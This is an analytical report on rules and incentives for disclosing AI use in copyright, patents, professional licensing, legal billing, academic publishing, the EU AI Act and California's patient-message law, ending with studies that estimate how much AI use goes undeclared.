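
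The rules also allow for honest mistakes. A court can disregard a registration only if the applicant knew it was inaccurate or deliberately avoided finding out, so a photographer who didn't realize that an editing tool used AI should be safe. Applicants can correct old registrations, but nobody is likely to make them. Jackson Kelly's *Copyright Office Provides Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Office had no plans to check registrations filed before March 2023.

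Royalties can also depend on a human author. American streaming services pay certain song royalties into a common pool, and the Copyright Office has told the organization distributing them that songs without human authorship do not qualify. Putting a person's name on an AI-generated song can therefore make it look eligible. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with fraud involving AI-generated songs, though the alleged scheme also relied on bots that played the songs billions of times.

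Hong Kong removes most of this incentive. Its Copyright Ordinance treats whoever made the arrangements needed to create a computer-generated work as its author. The United Kingdom adopted the same approach in 1988, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, which ran Thaler's case. A Hong Kong designer could claim copyright in a fully AI-generated poster without pretending to have drawn it. She would still gain a little by pretending, because copyright in a computer-generated work lasts 50 years from its creation, while a human author's copyright lasts for life plus 50 years.

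### Patents ask for a human inventor but seldom ask about AI

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after filing. Thaler also filed a patent application that named an AI, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case as well.

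American patent law credits the person who conceived an invention, meaning the person who formed a definite and complete idea of it. In February 2024, the Patent Office advised that a person who used AI had to have contributed significantly to an invention to count as its inventor. Courts had developed that test to decide which members of a human team were inventors. The office withdrew the advice in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception to the person who used it.

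That still leaves a hard case. A chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. She reads the structure it proposes, understands why it should work and confirms it in the laboratory. She now has a complete idea of the molecule in her mind, but the idea came from the model. Almost any competent user can be an inventor if reading and understanding count as conception, but otherwise she may have nothing to patent, however good her experiments were. Examiners can follow the guidance, but courts will have to decide which view is right.

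A copyright applicant must routinely report AI use, but the Patent Office said in April 2024 that patent applicants have no general duty to do so. They must disclose information that bears on whether the invention qualifies for a patent, which would include evidence that no person conceived it. Each inventor also signs a statement claiming to be an original inventor, and examiners normally presume that the right inventors are named. In practice, the chemist has to report the model's role only if she concludes that it undermines her own application.

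The chemist also has more to lose by disclosing the AI's role. The designer can exclude the AI-generated background and keep her lettering, but the chemist can't separate out the AI's part of a single molecule and patent the rest. If no human conceived the molecule, the claim fails entirely. Hiding that fact is risky, because a court can make the whole patent unenforceable if it finds deliberate deception about something decisive. But a competitor would first have to discover how the idea arose, perhaps years later, from whatever notes and chat logs the chemist kept.

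### Seals and licenses

Engineering rules come closer to regulating how the work is done. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which many American states follow in some form, defines "responsible charge" as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans not prepared under their direction and control. These rules target plan stamping, in which an engineer sells a seal to someone who already has finished drawings.

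Suppose one engineer sets the loads and materials for a footbridge, has an AI draft the plans, checks the calculations and changes the design where it falls short. A second engineer receives finished AI-generated plans from a builder and checks them just as thoroughly. The first has a good claim to being in responsible charge. The second may be stamping someone else's plans, even if the two sets of drawings are identical. Some states, however, let an engineer adopt outside work after a full review. The permit office would have difficulty telling which way an engineer had worked.

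The society's Board of Ethical Review considered AI drafting in its Case 24-02. An engineer had used AI to write a report and prepare design documents, then checked the report thoroughly but gave the design documents only a cursory review. The design documents contained misaligned dimensions and left out safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the design, though it did not object to AI drafting as such. It also concluded that engineers need not tell a client about AI unless their contract requires it. A client can therefore be entitled to proper supervision of AI work without being entitled to know that AI was used.

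In medicine and law, a signature is often valuable because only licensed people may do the work. Only licensed practitioners may prescribe most medicines, and with few exceptions only lawyers may represent other people in court. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the seller of a web program for preparing bankruptcy papers had practiced law without a license, partly because the program chose which property the customer should claim as exempt from creditors. A bankruptcy lawyer could lawfully have used similar software, checked the papers and filed them.

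These monopolies exist so that a trained person will examine the problem and answer for the advice. But someone who already has a license must still examine each new patient's or client's problem. A pharmacist can confirm that a doctor is licensed, but usually can't tell whether she thought about the prescription. Anyone selling AI advice in a field reserved for licensees therefore needs a licensee's name, which the licensee can supply in seconds. Licensees who sign without exercising any judgment may breach their professional duties, but a prescription signed this way looks the same as one the doctor considered.

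Medicare, the American insurance program for older people, normally pays for a nurse practitioner's services at 85% of the doctor's rate, but it pays the full rate if the practice can bill the visit under a supervising doctor's name. Software has no medical license, so Medicare usually pays nothing for its work unless the practice bills that work under a doctor's name. One exception is software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Medicare pays for this test without requiring a doctor to interpret the image, so the clinic gains nothing by pretending that one did.

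### Charging for hours that AI saved

Lawyers who bill by the hour may be tempted to charge for time that AI saved them. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), on lawyers' use of generative AI, says that they may charge only for the time they actually spend. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to instruct the AI can bill those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not the hours it would have taken to write the draft without AI.

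Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and used to spend ten hours on a contract, for a bill of $4,000. If she now uses AI and spends 15 minutes on instructions and two hours on review, the honest bill is $900. She could collect another $3,100 by hiding the AI and billing for ten hours. The client sees only a list of hours and a finished contract, so the old price may seem normal.

One advantage of hourly billing is that it pays the lawyer to check the draft. A third hour of review would earn her another $400, while skipping the review would cost her $800. Under a fixed fee, she would receive the same amount whether or not she read the draft, so reviewing it would reduce her profit. A client worried about invented hours might prefer a fixed fee, but would then have more reason to worry that the review was only nominal.

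Formal Opinion 512 also warns that charging the usual fixed fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. This protects clients from paying for work that nobody did, but it gives lawyers a reason not to mention the AI. The Virginia State Bar's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901, by contrast, considers the value of the result and does not treat a fixed fee as unreasonable merely because AI saved time. Under that approach, a lawyer can disclose the use of AI and keep the fee if the client still thinks the contract is worth it.

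The bar association does require some openness. Lawyers must answer a client who asks about AI, and must raise the matter themselves when it affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own rules, and a client who suspects nothing is unlikely to ask. (Lawyers' duties to verify what they file in court are a separate matter.)

### Would crediting the machine make people more honest?

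Ryan Abbott, the lawyer who argued Thaler's copyright appeal, thinks the law causes some of this concealment. In *Disrupting Creativity* (2023), he and Elizabeth Rothman argue that copyright should protect AI-generated works, with the machine acknowledged as the author and a person or company owning the rights. At present, someone who admits that a machine made a picture gets no copyright, but may get it by falsely claiming to have made the picture. Abbott and Rothman's proposal would remove this reason to lie and stop people who merely pressed a button from claiming the same credit as real artists.

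The argument for abolishing the human authorship requirement is good for fully generated works. Abolishing it would reduce the copyright part of *b* to zero, and Thaler's experience shows that an applicant can lose copyright protection by being candid. The argument is weaker for works that mix human and AI material, because existing rules already let an honest applicant protect the human part. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the requirement will have little practical effect, since it still allows protection for work made with AI. If so, abolishing it would not change many people's incentives.

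The Copyright Office mainly objects that AI-generated works need no further encouragement. Developers already have patents, trade secrets and copyright in their software, and large amounts of cheap material could make it harder for human authors to earn a living. The Office cites the record company Universal Music Group, which warned that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. But those tracks appeared while the law denied copyright to purely AI-generated music, so withholding protection evidently didn't prevent them. Granting protection might still make things worse by letting the producers of such tracks sue musicians who copied them.

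The proposal would leave many other reasons to hide AI use. A client who wants a hand-painted poster would not pay the same for a generated one even if both had copyright, and the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured had nothing to do with ownership. Patents, professional licences and hourly fees would also still favor human work.

Owning AI-generated work does not require anyone to label it either. Hong Kong's rule gives the designer her copyright without making her tell a customer how she made the poster. In comments to the Copyright Office, Abbott suggested a legal presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of its output. That would settle who owns a picture, but it could name a person or company as the author when the machine should be named. A reform meant to produce openness would have to require accurate credit as well as remove the penalty for giving it. Comparing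 how often sellers label AI images in Hong Kong and in the United States would help show whether ownership makes much difference to labelling.

### When AI gets the credit

Some people gain by emphasizing AI's part and hiding the human work, as when investors are paying for automation. In 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had promised that AI would complete purchases, while workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

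The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, and credited Claude openly. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

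Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it benefits commercially from crediting Claude with a famous proof. Alpöge also had little to lose by sharing the credit, because nobody had to take his word for the result. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A patient who gets a message from a doctor has no such check and has to rely on the name at the bottom. Copyright also gave Alpöge no reason to claim the discovery for himself, since it does not protect mathematical facts.

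It is harder to tell who did what in a biological discovery. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN also reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

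Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). That addresses the suspicion of a leak, but not how much people steered the search. A list of what the scientists told the agents to look for, and which results they set aside, would be better evidence of that than the number of agents or hours. If Mestre is right about the guidance, calling the discovery "Claude-led" gives the AI some credit that belongs to the people who steered it.

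Anyone seeking to patent a new use of these enzymes would have the opposite incentive, because they would have to name a person who conceived it. A competitor challenging the patent could quote Anthropic's statement that Claude agents found the system.

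## Writing a disclosure rule and deciding whether human review cancels it

Anthropic chose for itself how much to tell the public about Claude's part in the enzyme discovery, but an institution that wants this information from everybody has to write a rule. Whoever drafts it must decide which uses of AI it covers, whom the signer has to tell and in how much detail, and whether a careful human review removes the duty. Academic journals, which have several years' experience with these decisions, generally expect authors to both check AI output and disclose it, while the European Union and California let human review replace disclosure.

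### Which uses to cover

*AI Disclosure with DAISY* compares the policies of 11 major publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley. Under these policies, authors typically don't have to report AI that only corrected their grammar or style, but they do have to report AI that generated text, code, tables, images or ideas. All 11 publishers refuse to list an AI as an author.

Disclosure rules differ in which uses of AI they cover. Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Publishing*, report on a panel discussion among editors of statistical and medical journals. Wiley's rule covers AI that substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript, but exempts basic help with spelling and grammar. The *Annals of Statistics* had no AI rule for authors at the time of the panel and relied on its general standards. The International Committee of Medical Journal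 Editors set out a broader rule in the January 2024 update of its recommendations. It asked authors to describe their use of chatbots and similar tools in both the cover letter and the paper. In the paper, help with writing belongs in the acknowledgments, and help with data, analysis or figures belongs in the methods section.

Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences, and 29 of those policies borrow closely from professional societies. Two of those societies, AAAI and IEEE, want authors to disclose any use of generative AI but give little further guidance. The ACL, the society behind the language-technology conference EMNLP, makes disclosure depend on whether the AI produced new text or ideas. The ACM tells authors who are unsure to "err on the side of caution" and disclose.

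Exempting light editing spares authors a statement that would tell readers very little. Yet authors disclose editing more than any other use. Among the AI-use statements that Mohapatra and Pruthi collected, 81.4% at EMNLP 2025 and 96.5% at ICLR 2026 mentioned editing the paper. Only about 2% at either conference mentioned generating synthetic data, the use that their survey respondents most wanted to hear about. The most likely reason for the gap is that far more people use AI for editing, but editing is also the easiest use to admit.

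Authors find it hard to tell where AI help with language ends and new text begins. In a workshop for the DAISY project, a professor who had also worked as a journal editor said of AI help with language that "it would never cross my mind to declare that". She later remembered that she had also asked AI for catchier titles, which are new text. Others worried that a phrase like "used to improve grammar" could hide a much larger contribution from AI.

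Wiley requires authors to disclose AI translation, and the computer scientists in the survey rated the need to disclose it at 3.31 on a five-point scale, well above editing, perhaps because a translation can introduce errors that the author doesn't notice. But an author who discloses it may also reveal to referees that English is not her first language. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding that part of the statement until the referees have finished.

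They also propose replacing words like "substantial" with a list of tasks. Disclosure would be mandatory for synthetic data, theoretical frameworks and new hypotheses, optional for editing and formatting references, and recommended for most things in between. A list is easier to apply and harder for an author to avoid by persuading herself it doesn't cover her case. But disclosure is only recommended for "drafting parts of a research paper", so an author could let an AI draft much of a paper without having to report it. The list reflects what 109 computer scientists care about, and a historian or a medical editor might well sort the tasks differently.

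### Whom to tell, and how much

Referees need to know about AI use before they decide on a paper, and readers need to know afterwards. EMNLP 2025 let authors disclose it either in the paper or in the submission checklist. ICLR 2026 asked for a separate section in the paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend both a statement in the paper for readers and a checklist field for referees.

*JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, has one of the most detailed disclosure rules. Authors must give the tool, version, developer, date and purpose, and identify the content affected. The American Statistical Association asks authors to say only that AI helped and with which part. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at *JAMA*, argued on the panel that other researchers need the details, including the prompts, to evaluate and reproduce the work.

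An audience member then described consulting many models in about a hundred exchanges and losing track of which model had contributed what. Paul Albert, who co-edits the Wiley journal *Statistics in Medicine*, recommended reporting exactly that. Minge Xie, another editor, agreed that journals need an account of the process, not a file of prompts. Leaving out the prompts seems right, but the number of attempts can matter a great deal. Mark Glickman, the moderator, pointed out that a researcher who tries many models and keeps the answer she likes best may distort the statistical results, and a reader who hears only about the last model can't allow for that.

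Memory also limits how much detail a disclosure rule can get from authors. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* cites an experiment in which people often misremembered, a week later, whether ideas had been theirs or the AI's. They did worst on work that mixed the two. An author who writes the disclosure statement on the day of submission may be trying to remember which ideas came from the AI over months of such work.

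A form can help authors disclose AI use. In DAISY, an online form, they record how much AI contributed to each of six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and what a person reviewed. When 31 academics wrote a statement without the form and then with it, the second version was 127 characters longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Authors can still fill in the form incorrectly.

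Standard disclosure wording can be thorough and still give readers little information about any one paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 different ICLR submissions, and shared authors didn't explain the repetition. The statement said that a language model had polished the prose, that the authors had developed all the ideas, and that they took full responsibility. This may have been true of some of the papers, but readers can't tell which ones from identical text.

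Statements also tend to leave out what readers most want to know about the authors' own role. In the survey, 62% expected an account of human oversight and 71% expected the authors to accept responsibility, but authors did so in only 2% of the EMNLP statements and 23% of the ICLR statements. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed things AI had not done, which respondents considered the least necessary detail.

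Referees sign off on papers too, and the rules for them mostly concern confidentiality. Wiley forbids them to give a manuscript to an AI system or have AI generate the report, but lets them use AI to polish or organize their own thoughts. The *Journal of Data Science* had no explicit rule for referees. Albert had received a plainly AI-generated report that recommended acceptance, and he thought referees could perhaps disclose the help that Wiley allows.

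### Journals expect both checking and disclosure

*JAMA* requires authors to disclose AI use even though they must also verify everything the AI produced and accept full responsibility for it. The *Journal of Data Science* wants authors to validate the work and name the tool. Even Xie, who thinks journals can't police AI use and should judge papers on their merits, expects authors to be open about it. Nothing in the panel's account suggests that a journal would accept careful checking in place of disclosure.

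Respondents to Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey saw less need for disclosure as human involvement rose, which might seem to favor a different approach. Compared with questions that didn't mention human involvement, ratings of the need for disclosure fell by 0.44 points when the author had done most of the work and checked the AI closely. They rose by 0.49 when the AI had done most of the work and the author had checked it loosely. The size of the effect varied by task. In data analysis, light involvement raised the median rating by a full point, and the researchers suggest that respondents feared errors. In generating ideas and designing research, close involvement made the larger difference.

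The survey gives weak support for exempting reviewed work. Even with close involvement, the average rating was about 2.5, halfway between "rarely" and "sometimes" necessary, which supports requiring less disclosure from these authors rather than none. The survey also varied how much the author contributed and how closely she checked at the same time. Respondents didn't rate the case where a review exemption matters most, in which an AI writes nearly everything and a person then checks it carefully.

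### The European exemption for reviewed text

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They don't have to disclose it if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

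The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated July 20, 2026, explain which texts the disclosure rule covers. "Published" means available to a fairly large and open-ended group of readers, so the rule doesn't cover a consultant's advice to a client or, presumably, a doctor's message to a patient. It does cover an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council, a weather institute's storm warning on social media, and a listed company's report to investors, but not fantasy novels.

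The exemption covers only text. Article 50(4) also requires a label on deep fakes, meaning AI-generated images, audio or video that could pass for real, and an editor's review doesn't remove that requirement. A newspaper may therefore print an unlabelled AI-written report beside a labelled AI-generated photograph.

In points 133 to 138 of the guidelines, the European Commission defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. The review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor exercises real authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including factual accuracy and the reliability of the sources.

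Checking spelling or grammar is not enough to cancel the disclosure requirement. Neither is an automated review, having an editorial policy, or cursory approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the substance. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed 10,000 foreclosure papers a month, would not have qualified. The Commission's standard is close to the distinction between nominal and substantive review, but the Commission mentions the authority to reject a text only under editorial control and doesn't say how much time a reviewer needs.

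A publisher can also lose the exemption after the review. Suppose an editor checks and approves an AI-written article about flood defenses, and the website's software then has an AI rewrite it for phone screens. The Commission treats the new version as unreviewed AI-generated text, because any substantive AI change after sign-off voids the exemption. The editor has to check the new version or label it. Publishers whose software rewrites text automatically therefore need to do the human check last to keep the exemption.

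In the Commission's examples, an AI-generated sustainability report qualifies if professionals in a relevant department, such as compliance, have reviewed it, and so does an AI-assisted translation of a human-written article if a person has reviewed the translation. A self-published AI-generated book on climate change does not qualify if no competent person has reviewed it. Articles that a second AI has edited and a person has checked only for grammar do not qualify either.

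One of the examples is less helpful. It says AI-generated safety warnings qualify if a public official has "approved" them before they go out, but not whether the official checked any facts. Given the rest of the guidelines, the official must have done so, but an agency in a hurry could take approval alone to be enough. The Commission's web page of answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, could mislead in the same way, because its definition of human review omits the sentence that makes fact-checking the minimum.

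The second condition, editorial responsibility, requires a person or organization to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find. A reader can then see who is responsible for the article, but not that an AI wrote it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50(4) means. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the rule, but a reader who sees no label may have no reason to complain.

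### What a publisher has to keep on file

Publishers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on June 10, 2026. Its section on labeling has 192 signatories, including Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania (European Commission, 2026).

A signatory that wants to rely on the exemption must have a policy for human review or editorial control. It must record the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and give an overview of the procedures and staff assigned to the task. It does not have to document the review of any individual text, and recording the kind of review is optional. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies already working under editorial standards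 may rely on their existing procedures.

These records don't match the test in the guidelines. The Commission won't accept the mere existence of an editorial policy as review, but a policy and a list of people are most of what a signatory must have on file. If an authority asks about one article, the publisher can produce everything the code requires without showing that anybody checked that article. The Commission also says that authorities will concentrate on whether signatories have followed the code, while organizations that haven't signed may face more requests for information. Signing could therefore make it less likely that anyone asks about a particular review.

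Demanding more would require a small newsroom to log every check on every story. Logs of an editor's queries could also reveal a confidential source, and the code specifically protects journalists' sources. But a publisher could record who checked an article and when without recording what they discussed.

The law firm DLA Piper, in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), expects the exemption to be most useful to organizations that can document a real editorial process. It notes that publishers, banks and insurers often want to know who reviewed a text, against which policy, and how responsibility was recorded. A cautious company will probably follow this sensible advice, but a careless one can sign the code and keep much less documentation.

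### California's "read and reviewed"

California's rule for patient messages has a similar exemption but lacks the definition. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. In a letter or email, the AI notice must appear prominently at the beginning. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

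The statute defines eight terms, including "clinic", but not "read and reviewed". It doesn't require the reviewer to check any facts, know the patient or work in the relevant field, and its definition of a provider includes dentists and physical therapists as well as doctors. It doesn't require a record of the review or provide for audits.

The doctor who skims the draft about the hepatitis B vaccine and presses send has not reviewed it by the Commission's standard, because she didn't check the fact. Under California's statute, she has certainly read it, and she could argue that reading it attentively was a review. A court or a licensing board might disagree, but the statute gives them little guidance.

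The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) describes the April 2024 version of the bill, which would have required a notice even on written messages that a provider had reviewed. The notice would have said that AI generated the message and a human reviewed it. On June 27, the legislature replaced this requirement with the exemption. The Medical Board of California is one of the bodies that enforce the law. Its *Legislative Analysis* (2024), prepared for a meeting that August, lists the exemption among the amendments but then describes the old notice as if it still applied.

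Doctors' organizations supported the exemption. Metnick, Spinelli and Watson (2024) report in *California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare* that several state medical associations worried providers would otherwise be put off using AI to save time. Farouk and Soares (2024), in *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, a letter on behalf of the state's hospital and medical associations, took a neutral position on the amended bill and acknowledged that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers or were generated by AI". Under the exemption, a patient need not be told that AI drafted a message, even if the doctor only skimmed it.

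The state's medical boards enforce the law against doctors, and the Medical Board expected only minor costs from handling complaints. That is probably realistic, because patients are unlikely to complain. A patient who receives a message without a notice can't tell whether a doctor wrote it, a doctor reviewed it, or the notice was illegally omitted.

A later California bill, AB 1979, shows how hard it is to legislate the quality of a review. It concerns software that supports clinical decisions, not messages. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), an earlier version required licensed professionals to exercise independent judgment when reviewing and approving AI-based decisions. The July 2 version instead requires employers to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals retain the ability to exercise that judgment. This is weaker in one respect,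 because a doctor can have the ability and not use it. But it also puts a duty on the employer, who decides how many drafts or alerts a doctor must handle in an hour.

### The case for the exemption

One argument for letting human review cancel disclosure compares AI to an associate at a law firm. When a partner signs a letter of advice that an associate drafted, the letter doesn't mention the associate, and few clients would want it to, since the partner has read the advice and will answer for it. On this view, AI is another way to produce a draft. If the signer has checked the content and accepts liability for it, the reader has everything that matters, and a notice would only distract from it.

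A notice can also be unfair to careful people. Schilke and Reimann found that a notice reduces trust even when it mentions a human review. If a rule always required a label, an editor who spent an afternoon verifying an AI draft would lose readers' trust, and so would an editor who verified nothing.

An exemption can reward the first editor. Take a small news site with an AI-written report on the town budget. Suppose that a label would cost it \$60 in lost readers, and that a proper fact-check would take \$40 of an editor's time. If the label is compulsory either way, the site pays \$60 without the check and \$100 with it. If a check removes the label, the site pays \$60 to label the report or \$40 to check it, so it saves \$20 by doing the check. (This leaves out what the site gains by catching an error, which would favor checking under either rule.)

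But the site could also publish without a label or a check. As with hiding AI use in general, this pays if the chance of exposure, *p*, is low enough. If the site would lose \$2,000 when somebody showed that there was no review, skipping both would cost it \$2,000 × *p* on average, which is less than the \$40 check when *p* is below 2%. The exemption therefore encourages real reviews only if falsely claiming a review is risky enough.

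### The case against it

The exemption itself makes *p* smaller. Suppose a former employee proves that an AI wrote the budget report. Under a rule without an exemption, that and the missing label are enough to show a breach. With the exemption, the site can answer that an editor checked the report, and somebody has to prove that no adequate check took place. A glaring error would help, but without one, and without a record for each article, an authority may have only the editor's word. The site could hide its use of AI under either rule, but the exemption gives it a lawful explanation if it is found out.

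The comparison with the law firm is also weaker than it looks. Clients often find out about the associate, because itemized bills list who worked on the matter and for how long. The partner can ask the associate where a claim came from, and the associate could lose their career by making one up. Above all, the comparison assumes that the partner read the letter, and an outsider can't tell whether that happened.

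A notice can also prompt someone else to check the message. The Assembly committee wanted patients to know about AI so that they could apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism" to what they read. The patient who received the vaccine message may remember that she never had the injection. If the message begins with a notice that AI generated it, she has a reason to trust her memory over the message, and the instructions for reaching a human tell her whom to ask. The exemption removes both the notice and the instructions. Metnick and colleagues warn that it could give patients a false sense of security, and advise health care providers not to let review become a rubber stamp.

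This argument is stronger for patients than for newspaper readers, because a patient knows things about her own body and history that a hurried doctor may overlook, while few readers can check a town's accounts. The argument also depends on people paying attention to the notice. If one appears on every message from the clinic, patients may stop noticing it or start to doubt sound advice that a doctor has checked thoroughly.

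Whether human review can replace disclosure also depends on what the reader wants from the signature. Someone reading about the town budget mainly needs the figures to be right, so a real fact-check gives her most of what a label would. An editor choosing between two scientists' papers wants to know what the scientists did themselves, which checking the AI's work doesn't show. Journals therefore have a reason to require disclosure even when they trust the author's review completely.

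An exemption is easiest to defend when readers care only about accuracy and an authority can find out whether the review took place. The EU limits its exemption to informative text and sets a demanding definition of review, but its code doesn't require records showing whether a particular review met that definition. California has no comparable definition or record requirement, and it applies the exemption to people who could often have spotted a mistake themselves.

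For patient messages, the combined notice in California's April 2024 draft looks like the better rule. It would have disclosed to the patient that AI generated the message and credited the doctor for reviewing it, though Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that some loss of trust would remain. A hospital could still print "reviewed by a human" under a message that nobody had read properly. But the hospital would then be making a specific claim to the patient, and a patient who found a mistake in the message could ask the Medical Board to investigate.

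## Measuring how much AI use goes undeclared

Undeclared use is AI use that someone didn't disclose even though a rule required it. It leaves no statement to count, and researchers, like a patient who receives a message without a notice, can't tell why a disclosure is missing. They have to estimate how much of the work involved AI and compare that with the number of declarations.

Studies measure undeclared AI use in three ways, each with its own error. Some estimate the share of AI text from the wording of many papers at once, which can't show which papers used AI or what for. Some run a detector on each text, but detectors miss AI writing and occasionally flag human writing. Others compare declarations with surveys in which researchers say whether they use AI, but someone who uses AI at work hasn't necessarily used it on a given paper. Depending on the method and the publication, the studies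 find between about four and forty uses of AI for each declaration.

### Counting words across many papers

Language models overuse certain words. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of the abstracts that people write and 11% of those that a model writes. If it appears in 3% of this year's abstracts, a model probably wrote about 20% of them, because 20% of 11% plus 80% of 1% is 3%. In practice, researchers use many words at once and find the mixture of human and AI vocabulary that best fits the whole collection.

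*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) applied this method to the adjectives in 5.2 million abstracts published in 5,114 leading journals between January 2021 and June 2025. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in February 2026. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned AI writing, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find.

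The estimated share of AI content rose from 2023 onward at similar rates in journals with and without an AI policy. It grew by an average of roughly 4% a month with a policy and 6% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.72).

This finding doesn't show that disclosure rules fail to get authors to disclose AI use. Nearly all the journals that require disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing, so AI use could keep rising even if every author obeyed the rules. The finding is also weak evidence on whether policies restrain AI use. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they couldn't compare the same journal before and after, and some policies may have been too new to affect papers already in press.

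Word counts also depend on AI text keeping a recognizable vocabulary. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 words associated with AI in the abstracts of engineering articles. In 2025 they appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words, about twice the 27.0 predicted from their earlier trend. Four equally formal words that are not especially common in AI text, such as "moreover", became rarer than predicted, so a shift toward formal writing alone does not explain the increase.

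But the 31 words peaked in June 2025 and were 12% less common by December. From the first half of the year to the second, use of "crucial" fell by 21% and use of "paradigm" rose by 78%. The models may have changed, or authors may have learned which words look suspicious. Anyone who relied on an old word list could have reported a decline in AI use that never happened. Word counts can also overestimate AI use if people who read a lot of AI prose begin to write like it.

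None of this can identify an individual. Even before ChatGPT, about a third of engineering abstracts contained at least one of Cokyasar's 31 words.

### What the 40-to-1 ratio divides

He and Bu also searched the full text of 164,579 papers for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) contained such a statement. In early 2023 the rate was only 0.01%, but by the first three months of 2025 it had reached 0.43%. For those three months, they estimated the ratio of AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1.

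The ratio is the estimated proportion of AI content divided by the disclosure rate. Since the disclosure rate was 0.43%, the estimated proportion must have been about 17%. He and Bu describe the result as one disclosure for every 40 papers showing statistical evidence of AI use, but nobody identified those papers. The 17% is an estimate for a large body of text as a whole, so if AI contributed a few sentences to many papers, the share of papers with some AI help could be well above 17%.

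The disclosure rate is less certain than the size of the study suggests. Only 4,513 of the full texts date from 2025, so 0.43% is at most 20 disclosures. Two-thirds of the full texts came from journals where more than three-quarters of articles are open access, because those were easier to download.

He and Bu may also have missed disclosures. They report only those in the methods and acknowledgments sections, although their supplement lists search patterns for other headings, including ethics statements and AI declarations. Some journals ask authors to disclose AI use in a cover letter or on a submission form, and no search of published papers can find those disclosures.

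Cokyasar found a much higher rate in a sample of 12,866 engineering articles that included subscription journals. In that sample, 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025 had a statement about AI writing help. Elsevier asks authors for a separate AI declaration, and 7.0% of its 2025 articles had one, compared with 2.2% at the open-access publisher MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar concludes that the overall rate largely reflects where publishers ask for a declaration.

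Replacing 0.43% with 3.7% in the calculation lowers the ratio from 40 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The lower ratio isn't a corrected estimate, because AI use kept growing during 2025 and is probably higher in engineering than in research generally. But it means the 40 to 1 ratio depends as much on where He and Bu looked for declarations as on authors' honesty.

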